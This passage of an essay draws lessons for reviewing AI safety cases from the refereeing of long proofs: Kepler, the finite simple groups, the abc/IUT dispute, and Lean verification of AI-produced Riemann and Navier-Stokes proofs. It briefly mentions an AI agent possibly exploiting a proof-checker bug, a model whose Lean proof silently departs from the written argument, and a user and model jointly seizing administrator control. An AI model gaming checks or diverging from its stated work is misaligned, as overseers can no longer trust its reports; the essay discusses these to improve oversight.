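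Smith describes an older experiment by Peters and Ceci in which reputation seems to have influenced referees. They took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the author names and institutions with invented ones, and sent the papers back to the journals that had printed them. Three journals noticed that they had already published the paper. The journals rejected eight of the other nine papers for poor quality. Either the first referees had been too generous to famous institutions or the second ones were too hard on unknown ones. A safety case carries its developer's name, so its reviewers are open to the same influence.

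### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is the best-documented case of refereeing a long argument that relies heavily on computing. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Wu-Yi Hsiang published a 100-page proof in a mathematics journal in 1993, and others soon found errors in it. Hsiang stood by the paper, but most mathematicians did not accept it.

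Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a new proof in August 1998. It divides space into cells, which turns a question about infinitely many balls into one about a single ball and its neighbours. A computer then lists every pattern of neighbours that might pack more densely than stacked oranges and rules them out one at a time. The proof consists of hundreds of pages of text and several large computer calculations. For one of these calculations, Hales and Ferguson each wrote a separate program so they could compare the results.

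The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field, gave the proof to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. His father, László, had proposed the first detailed strategy for a proof in 1953 and suggested using computers. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, most of the reviewing took place over three years in a seminar at Eötvös University in Hungary.

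In 2003 the panel reported that it was "99% certain" Hales's proof was sound but could not verify all the computer calculations, according to the mathematics website experimentalmath.info. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because "they have run out of energy". In the letter, quoted in a book chapter published by the National Academies, he also wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have let them finish.

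It is unclear what the 99 per cent measured. The referees had checked many individual claims and found each one essentially correct. This is good evidence that the authors were careful and the approach worked, but weaker evidence that there were no errors. If a proof has a thousand steps and exactly one is wrong, referees who check 300 steps at random have a 70 per cent chance of missing it. Most mathematicians had also believed the conjecture before there was any proof, so they wanted certainty about the argument, and confidence in the conclusion was of little use to them.

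The *Annals* published the paper anyway. It had planned to print a caveat with the paper but dropped it, so nothing in print showed readers of the 2005 article what the referees had not checked. The full proof appeared in another journal in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which they would not necessarily check the computer part line by line but would examine how the authors had tried to prevent errors. A safety assessor does roughly the same when a system is too complicated to check completely.

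Hales had already started looking for a way to verify the proof without relying on referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof in a formal language so that a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, could verify it. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) estimates that this took about 20 years of work in total, across groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. They finished in 2014 with around half a million lines of code. One set of calculations takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three groups have run all the checks, including an anonymous referee for the journal that published the result in 2017.

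The project also showed what the first referees had missed. A blog post by Cambridge University Press reports that they had checked many parts carefully and found no errors. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one. The significant error was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the original text, and was still there in the version published in 2006. It could be repaired, so the referees were right about the theorem even though one part of the argument they had approved did not hold.

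Flyspeck verified a rewritten version of the proof rather than the original. The rewrite used a simpler way of dividing space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. Before that, the text had grown to nearly 600 pages and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. People also still have to check one step by eye, because the team used two proof assistants and translated a statement from one to the other by hand. Hales calls this step the weakest link in the project.

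I find the labour most relevant to safety cases. Twelve experts worked for years on a problem they cared about, with full access to the argument and no deadline, and gave up from exhaustion. Apollo Research could spend at most 24 person-months on its first review inside OpenAI, and the formal check took about ten times that. It ended 16 years after the announcement, far longer than an AI developer could wait. MacPherson's remark about the manuscript suggests an easier improvement, which is to make the authors write more clearly before the referees begin.

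### The classification of the finite simple groups

The referees of the Kepler proof at least had all of it in front of them, which nobody had for the classification of the finite simple groups, because its proof is scattered over hundreds of papers, mostly from the 1950s to the early 1980s. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are made, much as whole numbers are products of primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

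Journals refereed the papers in the classification of finite simple groups one by one. A referee could check that a paper proved what it claimed, but would normally take the results it cited as given. No referee had the job of checking that the papers together covered every case. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced that the classification was complete.

Mathematicians cited the classification of finite simple groups as a theorem for about twenty years while part of its proof was unfinished. One large case, the quasithin groups, relied on a long, incomplete and unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled another, much smaller gap.

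None of this affected the list of groups. But only people who knew the methods could repair the proof, and there were fewer of them each year. After 1983 the main problem seemed to be solved, so the field had little to attract young mathematicians, and those who had done the work were getting older. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began writing a second, more unified proof, partly so that others could learn it by reading. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared.

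A reviewer can easily overlook a defeater like the quasithin gap in a safety case, because each document may be fine while the claim connecting them depends on unfinished work. Looking for such a gap takes less specialist knowledge than checking the proofs. Someone has to list every result the argument depends on and ask to see each one.

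## When the few specialists disagree: the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. Fourteen years later, a small group of specialists still maintains that the proof is complete. Others who have studied it think one step lacks a valid argument, and most number theorists have stopped trying to check the proof themselves. A board that received such conflicting advice about a safety case would be in a similar position, but would have to decide by a deadline.

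### What the conjecture says

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers that share no factor. The radical of such a sum is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210, which is ten times c. The radical is usually larger than c. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the radical is only 30 because 27 and 32 are powers of 3 and 2.

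The conjecture limits how many exceptions there can be. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) gives a version in which, for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many triples have c larger than the radical raised to the power 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the sum 5 + 27 = 32 no longer counts as an exception, since 30 to the power 1.1 is about 42. The triple 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 is much more extreme. Its two large numbers are 3^10 × 109 and 23^5, so its radical is only 15,042, and it still counts at ε = 0.5.

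A proof would settle many other questions at once. Suppose that x^n + y^n = z^n, with no common factor. The radical of these three powers is at most xyz, which is less than z^3. If n is 4 or more, z^n is therefore much larger than the radical, and every solution is an exception of the kind the conjecture limits. So for each such n there can be only finitely many solutions. (Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved by other means, says there are none.)

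### How number theorists received the proof

Mochizuki's four papers on what he named inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) ran to about 500 pages and relied on two decades of his earlier work. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a plan for translating the proof into computer code, lists 17 earlier papers whose results the code would eventually have to include. Mochizuki also invented much of the theory's vocabulary. The catalogue entry for the last of the four papers, *Inter-universal Teichmüller theory. IV* (2021), includes keywords such as "alien arithmetic holomorphic structure" and "log-theta-lattice".

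Number theorists took the claim seriously because Mochizuki had already proved important results, but few got far with the papers. Three months after they appeared, O'Neil, who trained as a number theorist, argued that the conjecture had not been proved. In her view, someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work out what he means.

In December 2015, Oxford University hosted a workshop where arithmetic geometers who were new to the theory tried to work through it together. Kiran Kedlaya, who took part, recalls in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that he found the workshop very enlightening but it produced no breakthrough in the community's understanding. Another workshop followed in Kyoto in 2016.

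By then four mathematicians had said they had read the whole proof and believed it. All of them had spent time with Mochizuki in Kyoto. One of them, Ivan Fesenko of the University of Nottingham, estimated that even an expert in arithmetic geometry would need about 500 hours to understand the work.

Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until they have some confidence that the theory is correct, which they can't gain without studying them. He also complains that when he tells people the disputed logic is simple, they feel insulted or reply that something so simple couldn't imply the abc conjecture.

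### The disputed step

The proof associates an elliptic curve with each triple. The curve has a height, a number that tends to be larger when a, b and c are larger. Mochizuki wants to show that the height can't be much greater than the radical allows.

Mochizuki illustrates the idea with ordinary whole numbers. The height of a whole number is its logarithm, which is roughly proportional to its number of digits. Raising the number to the Nth power multiplies its height h by N. Suppose someone could show that, in a suitable setting, doing so changes the height by at most some error E. Then Nh would be at most h + E, so h would be at most E/(N − 1). For example, with N = 5 and E = 20, h would be at most 5.

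To find such a setting, Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and glues each number in one copy to its Nth power in the other. This preserves multiplication but not addition. If N is 2, then 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is true, but 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 9 = 25, which is false. Mochizuki claims that the shared multiplication and certain symmetry groups are enough to build a common container in which he can compare the two copies, though with some blurring. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes this container. Corollary 3.12 uses it to compare the two heights, and the proof of the abc conjecture depends on that comparison.

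In March 2018 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who won a Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They came away convinced that the proof had a serious gap at Corollary 3.12. In their report, they simplify the theory by treating the identical copies as one object. Heights in different parts of the construction then have to be on compatible scales, and Scholze and Stix found that they are not. The mismatch is like changing pounds into dollars, then yen, then back into pounds, and ending up with nine times the original amount.

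Allowing more blurring can make the scales agree, but then the inequality becomes useless. In the whole-number illustration, the error E would have to be as large as (N − 1)h. The inequality would then reduce to Nh ≤ Nh, which holds for every height and so sets no limit on it.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified away what mattered. He argues that the copies have to stay separate even though they look the same, because each has a different role. *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, his long reply of 2021, gives the example of a line segment. Its two ends are both points, but anyone who treats them as the same point turns the segment into a loop. He agrees that the simplified theory fails, but denies that it is his theory.

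Scholze and Stix did not think that Mochizuki had explained what the extra copies achieve. A reader's comment under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a post on the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog, quotes Scholze as writing two years later, in 2020, that there is "just no way" for anything like Mochizuki's approach to work. This claim is stronger than saying that a step lacks a proof, and someone could accept the weaker claim but reject the stronger one.

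### Whether the critics had studied enough

Fesenko replied that the critics had not studied the theory for long enough. His reply has some merit, because a week of discussion is short for a theory of this size and Scholze is famous for work in a neighbouring field rather than IUT.

If only people who have finished studying the theory count as qualified, the qualified people will tend to agree whether or not the proof is right. Suppose 40 number theorists start reading. Thirty-six get stuck at Corollary 3.12 and return to their own research, while the four who find it convincing read to the end. Those four are then the only qualified readers, and all of them endorse the proof. They would also endorse it if the step were wrong and they had all missed the error, perhaps because they had all learned the theory from its author.

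Fesenko's argument also requires critics to spend hundreds of hours because other people say it will be worthwhile. Such recommendations are a reasonable basis for deciding what to study, but they don't replace the missing explanation. A proof is supposed to be transferable, so a reader who objects to one step can expect an answer about that step, even if she has to read another paper first.

### Joshi's third position

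Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona disagrees with both sides. He thinks Mochizuki's strategy can work but that the published papers leave out an essential part. The strategy needs several versions of the same arithmetic that really are distinct, just as one surface can carry many different geometries. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024), Joshi writes that Mochizuki claims these versions exist but never establishes that they do. Joshi says his own papers construct them and so complete the proof.

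In 2024 Mochizuki dismissed Joshi's papers as the work of someone who did not understand IUT, and Scholze said that he did not find a proof in them either. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, then declared every assertion in the Scholze-Stix report mathematically false and Mochizuki's proof incomplete. A year earlier he had credited Scholze and Stix with first pointing out that the proof was incomplete. The two statements may be compatible if Joshi means that Scholze and Stix noticed a real gap but gave wrong reasons for it.

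A third specialist is little help to a layperson if nobody else confirms his work. But Joshi agrees with Scholze and Stix that the published argument is incomplete, even though he has an interest in rescuing the strategy. His agreement is therefore more informative than his claim to have filled the gap himself.

### Publication in PRIMS

In April 2020 Kyoto University announced that *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS) had accepted the four papers after a review of more than seven years. Mochizuki's own institute runs the journal, and he was its chief editor, but he took no part in the decision. A special committee led by two other mathematicians at the institute, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, handled the papers.

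The journal disclosed this arrangement, but not the names of the referees or their reports. Journals normally keep those confidential, and editors often publish in their own journals if they stay out of the decision. But readers of the PRIMS papers already knew about a specific objection from two prominent mathematicians, and they wanted to know how the referees had dealt with it. In April 2020 several experts, including Scholze, debated the step in public. The editors acknowledged receiving a copy of that discussion and went ahead with publication, but they never published an explanation of why the objection failed.

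Goldman's test for a second expert's agreement also applies to a journal's acceptance. Suppose an outsider gives the proof a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the PRIMS committee would have a 95 per cent chance of accepting a sound proof. If it would have an 80 per cent chance of accepting an unsound one, its acceptance raises the outsider's estimate only to about 54 per cent. If it would have only a 20 per cent chance of accepting an unsound one, the estimate rises to about 83 per cent.

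These numbers are invented, and the committee may have been much stricter than 0.8 implies, but outsiders had no way to tell. Excluding Mochizuki from the decision removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the people who decided were still his colleagues. Hardly anyone outside his circle claimed to understand the papers, so the editors may also have had to choose referees who had learned the theory from its supporters. Another journal would have had the same difficulty. Publishing the referees' answer to Scholze and Stix anonymously would have helped more than changing journals, because other specialists could then have examined it.

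The papers appeared in March 2021, and few people changed their minds. Woit wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that support now seemed to come only from a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Scholze repeated his objection in a review for zbMATH, a database of published mathematics.

### Mochizuki's computer code

Both sides have since become interested in Lean, a proof assistant. Mochizuki discussed it in his October 2025 survey of the dispute, *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, and described his group's progress in April 2026.

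Mochizuki regards the logic of his proof as simple and wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it, rather than to find out whether the proof is correct. He thinks Lean suits this purpose because a computer can check code in a fraction of a second without getting tired or taking offence. He plans five stages, starting with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 and ending with the numerical estimates. In April his group was still early in the first stage.

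The existing code covers only the last part of that first stage. Mochizuki splits the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in two by adding an intermediate result, which he calls "Theorem 3.11.5" and which is not in the published papers. His group had written code for the part after this result and was still working on the part before it. He calls the code skeletal and not yet ready for release, but claims that it records the logic of the final portion of the theory "in a nonnegatable fashion".

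Without the code, outsiders can't tell how much this shows. A skeleton leaves out the details of the objects it describes and assumes a few stated properties instead. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from those properties, but not that the objects in the IUT papers have them. If a disputed claim is among the assumptions, Lean will accept the code whether or not the claim is true.

### The LANA project

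A separate group, the LANA project ("Lean for ANAbelian geometry"), had been working on the same step in secret. It began preparations in autumn 2023 and full-scale work in September 2024. ZEN University, an online university in Japan, announced the project on 31 March 2026. Its goals are to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, Mochizuki's original field, and to verify IUT.

The project's five core members seem well chosen for a dispute like this, partly because it would be hard to accuse the group of wanting the proof to fail. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz had led a Lean project that verified a difficult theorem of Scholze's, and Topaz also works in anabelian geometry. Hoshi, from Mochizuki's institute, joined to explain IUT to the others and is also a partner in Mochizuki's own formalisation work. The leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a sympathetic popular book about the theory.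 Kedlaya thought that Scholze and Stix's apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication, and he offered to use his standing to promote the proof if the project found it correct.

The members spent more than a year discussing the theory at meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. They kept getting stuck on the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In his statement for ZEN University, Hoshi said he had tried to convey the logic of this step, but that many members still felt "some insurmountable wall there". He regretted not having fully done his job. He also doubted that many people outside IUT had ever tried so seriously to understand the theory.

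This is the best available test of Fesenko's claim. The members studied for a long time with a willing teacher from Kyoto, and most of them still couldn't follow the step. They may need more time, as they acknowledge, but too little study is a much weaker explanation in 2026 than it was in 2015.

On 17 July 2026 LANA published an interim report. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the report identifies two things that the original papers do not clearly explain. Both concern the q-pilot, an object that corresponds to the original height in the whole-number illustration. First, the papers calculate its size in two ways and treat the results as automatically equal, but many LANA members could not see why they must be equal. Second, the algorithm that builds the common container has several possible outputs, and the papers do not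 make clear how one of them can be identified with the data that the input determines.

LANA's report is a mathematical analysis by people, not the result of a computer check, and they still have to put the disputed points into a form that Lean can process. They continue to suspend judgement on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture, because they don't know whether they have found a real gap in the proof or just don't understand it well enough.

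In a comment on Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026), the reader Wolfgang Keller quotes the report's section on Scholze and Stix. LANA agrees that the scales in their diagram do not match and that any correction would be too large to leave a useful inequality. The correction grows roughly with the square of a prime number ℓ used in the construction. However, LANA does not think Mochizuki's intended argument uses that diagram. It reads him as making the comparison within a single copy of the number system, so the mismatch "does not, by itself, establish a defect". The argument depends instead on a compatibility condition that LANA calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

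| | Is the published proof complete? | Does the Scholze-Stix contradiction refute the strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki | Yes | No |
| Scholze and Stix | No | Yes |
| Joshi | No | No |
| LANA, July 2026 | Undecided, but it has no proof of a needed condition | Not by itself |

Woit thinks that LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was one, and that the refereeing at PRIMS therefore failed. Keller objects that the two groups describe different problems. Both are partly right. Both groups find fault with the same passage of the third paper, and after eight years of explanation there is still no argument that satisfies outside readers. But if LANA's reading is correct, Scholze's stronger claim that no argument of this kind can work does not follow from the 2018 report.

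The July findings also make Mochizuki's April claim look premature. He wrote that his code had broken the vicious cycle for mathematicians who knew Lean well but IUT only slightly. He didn't name them, but he may have meant LANA members. Three months later, many LANA members still had no proof of the step.

### Disputes that outsiders can resolve

Outsiders could run a program that recovered a key and see for themselves that the encryption scheme SIKE was broken. No comparable test exists for the abc conjecture. It allows finitely many exceptions for every ε, so no single triple could refute it. Mochizuki, Fesenko and three co-authors later used IUT to derive a version with explicit numbers, which one triple could contradict in principle, but the numbers are far too large for any practical search. Refuting the proof would also leave the conjecture open.

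Outsiders can sometimes rely on the two sides agreeing about what went wrong. In 1993 a referee found a gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles acknowledged it, and he and Richard Taylor repaired the proof the following year. Nobody else had to judge whether the gap was real, because Wiles and the referee agreed about it. This can't happen if the author regards every objection as a misunderstanding, because the author then treats a reader's difficulty with the proof as evidence only about the reader.

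LANA has made the abc dispute a little more like Wiles's case by reducing a general argument about copies and labels to a specific condition. If Mochizuki's group released code that proved this condition from definitions LANA accepts, anyone could run it. If the code merely assumed the condition, LANA could point to the line that did so. Both sides would first have to agree that the definitions match the theory, which they haven't yet done.

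In the meantime, outsiders do not need to know who understands IUT best. Anyone who claims a proof has to supply every step, so other mathematicians can treat abc as unproved as long as specialists who have made a serious effort cannot find an argument for one of the steps. A board could likewise treat a disputed step in a safety case as unsupported until the developer answers the objection. Mathematicians lose little by waiting, but the developer would have to delay its model, which would give it a strong incentive to argue that the critics had not understood.

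## What computer-checked proofs settle and what they leave open

Lean is appealing in a dispute like the one over abc because a computer check doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. In 2026 AI companies published Lean code with some of their most ambitious mathematical claims, and mathematicians came to believe several of those claims before anyone had fully understood the arguments. Part of a safety case could be checked the same way, so it matters which doubts such a check removes.

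### How a proof assistant works

The user of a proof assistant first writes the theorem in a formal language, where every term has an exact definition. They then write the proof in the same language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Lean, one such proof assistant, treats a statement like a type in a programming language. The kernel accepts a proof only if its type matches the theorem, just as a function that takes a number won't accept a word. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

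People usually write short commands, or have an AI model write them, and other parts of Lean expand these into a complete proof. None of that software has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if a step doesn't follow.

Every proof starts from axioms. Lean users normally allow three: that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that objects become equal when a rule groups them together, and that one can pick a member of any nonempty collection. A command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether the proof relies on any others or has a gap.

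The kernel can have bugs too. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, which is harder, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers. However, these checkers all apply the same logical rules, so a flaw in the rules could get past all of them. Breitner therefore wrote a checker called con-leche that comes with its own formal proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that proof establishes that con-leche cannot accept an incorrect proof.

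### The statement at the top of the file

Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines n as even if n = 2r for some r. Given a = 2r and b = 2s, the sum is 2(r + s), and the kernel accepts the proof. But she typed the symbol for fractions where she meant whole numbers, so r can be 1.5, and 3 counts as even, as does every other whole number. Her theorem is therefore true but trivial. The steps are the same as in the correct proof, so the kernel will always accept them, and someone has to read the definition to catch the mistake.

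In a large project, the bad definition could be several files away from the theorem. The check of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how specialists deal with this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

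Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in number theory had vetted. Volunteers copied this statement into a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem was identical to it. People therefore had to vouch for one short statement and the definitions behind it, while computers checked the 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three usual axioms. One independent checking program took less than half an hour to check the whole proof.

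De Millo and colleagues expected long formal verifications to fail because nobody would read them. Nobody has read all of this one, but specialists believe it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof needed years to reach a similar figure. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

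### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze, the leading critic of Mochizuki's proof, had gained both certainty and understanding from an earlier project to check one of his own theorems by computer. He publicly asked Lean users to check it in December 2020. The theorem concerned "liquid vector spaces" and was part of his programme with Dustin Clausen to rebuild mathematical analysis using tools from algebra.

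Scholze thought this might be his most important theorem. He had spent much of 2019 struggling with the proof, and he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. Other mathematicians would probably use the result without rereading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. Some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture before a fatal error was found in it.

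Johan Commelin led the volunteers, and Adam Topaz later joined him as co-leader. They worked from a "blueprint", a readable plan that split the proof into small lemmas and linked each one to its Lean code. A volunteer could take on one lemma without understanding the whole theory, and Scholze answered questions when volunteers got stuck. The team also wrote files of examples that proved familiar facts about the main definitions, so readers could see the definitions meant what they should.

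By the end of May 2021 the volunteers had checked the part that worried Scholze. They finished checking the full theorem in July 2022, although the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists the project as completed in July 2021. The proof was correct apart from small imprecisions.

Scholze also learned why the proof worked. The volunteers had to formalise some convex geometry for one lemma, which made him realise that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin found a simpler substitute for one of the most advanced tools in the original argument. These insights came from people spending months on the translation, and if an AI model does it overnight, nobody has to understand the proof along the way.

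### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said on a press call that an internal model had found a flow that breaks down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Stan (2026) pointed out that evening, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, that the company had not yet published the proof. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for the result until it did.

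OpenAI then released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version of the proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and the proof came 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the Lean version in another 17 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, suspected that OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work. OpenAI denied this.

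The Lean code compiled, so few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, but they learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help review and explain new results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement, joined the group, which has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues mathematics.

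The theorem was also not quite the one that most researchers wanted. OpenAI proved that a fluid pushed by an outside force can break down, which is one of several kinds of answer the official problem allows, but most specialists cared about a fluid with no such force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force. A formal check can't detect this mismatch, because even if the Lean statement copied the official wording perfectly, that wording would still allow an answer that few specialists were looking for.

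### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code and its manuscript do not contain the same proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the problem with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so the check did not reveal the error in the original argument.

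The team documented two such differences in the Navier-Stokes proof. One is in a lemma that limits how rapidly a function can vary. To control that function's first m derivatives, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses m + 5, so the manuscript's result is stronger than the one Lean has checked. The other is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean version contains an extra quantity and is proved by a different method.

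Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code proves the theorem, but referees still need to check the manuscript as usual. A mathematician who used the lemma with m + 4 derivatives would be relying on something that no computer had checked.

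Differences like these are likely whenever a developer tells a model to keep revising the code until Lean accepts it. That procedure doesn't reward the model for staying close to the written argument. If the written argument has a flaw, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean code back into English doesn't solve this, because someone then has to check that translation.

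Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as the team did, although the team found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

By late November the Clay Institute had not awarded a prize. In September it had said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they had yet to release a file of numerical data for a key step, so nobody else could fully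 check the result.

OpenAI handled a later claim differently. In October it announced that a model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists then checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had a much smaller task than the Kepler referees because they only had to check the statement.

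### What Lean could do for a safety case

The invented safety case argues that a break-in would fail because neither an unskilled user nor the model can gain administrator control. A Lean proof of this would fail, even though the argument sounds complete in English, because no premise rules out the user and the model succeeding together. The user might phone an employee and talk them into revealing a password, which the model might then use to gain control. The developer would have to add a premise that the two can't succeed together, and its 200 tests of the model alone would not support it.

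A formal check can find this kind of gap without any specialist knowledge of AI. It would also show when a case depends on unfinished work, because the missing result would appear among the assumptions. The classification of the finite simple groups depended on unfinished work for two decades. Writing the logic in Lean used to be far too slow for a developer with a release date. If a model can now formalise a major theorem in 17 hours, it should be able to formalise the steps of a safety case quickly enough, at least where the claims are sufficiently precise.

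The finished code would show a board every premise that the conclusion depends on. But, as with Mochizuki's code, Lean would not check whether the premises are true. It could confirm the developer's calculation from 200 failed attempts, but not that the attempts were independent, or that they took place. It could also check the proof that Buhl and colleagues want about their debate game, but not whether training had brought the players close to their best possible play.

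Mathematicians can trace the Riemann proof back to three axioms they already accept. A safety case rests on premises about one particular model, and the board has to be convinced of each one separately.

The wording of the top claim is a problem too. Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof of it, so Alpöge had no control over the wording. No comparable library defines "sabotage" or "unskilled user". A developer that wrote both the definition and the argument could pick a definition that made the argument easy, perhaps without noticing. For example, it might count a break-in only if the attacker gained control within an hour. A regulator or an outside reviewer could reduce this risk by writing the top claim first and keeping it in a separate file, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis. Even that may not be enough, because the official Navier-Stokes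 problem had been public for 26 years when OpenAI solved a version that most specialists were not pursuing.

Boards would also read the case in English, and that version may differ from the argument the computer checked in code. The Navier-Stokes episode suggests that boards should ask someone to compare the two, starting with the premises.

### Signed records and replayable tests

Lean can't check whether a premise is true, so outsiders need another way to check the evidence for it. Some methods from computer security can help with part of this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character changes. Sutherland used one to confirm that his copy of the Riemann statement matched the published one. A digital signature lets anyone verify who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since.

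A developer could hash the log of every test attempt, then sign and publish the hashes on the day the tests end. Months later, it could show the logs to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and the reviewer could confirm that the logs match the hashes. The public would then know that nobody had edited the logs in the meantime, without seeing what they contain. A hash of the model would let the reviewer confirm that the developer tested the same version it later released.

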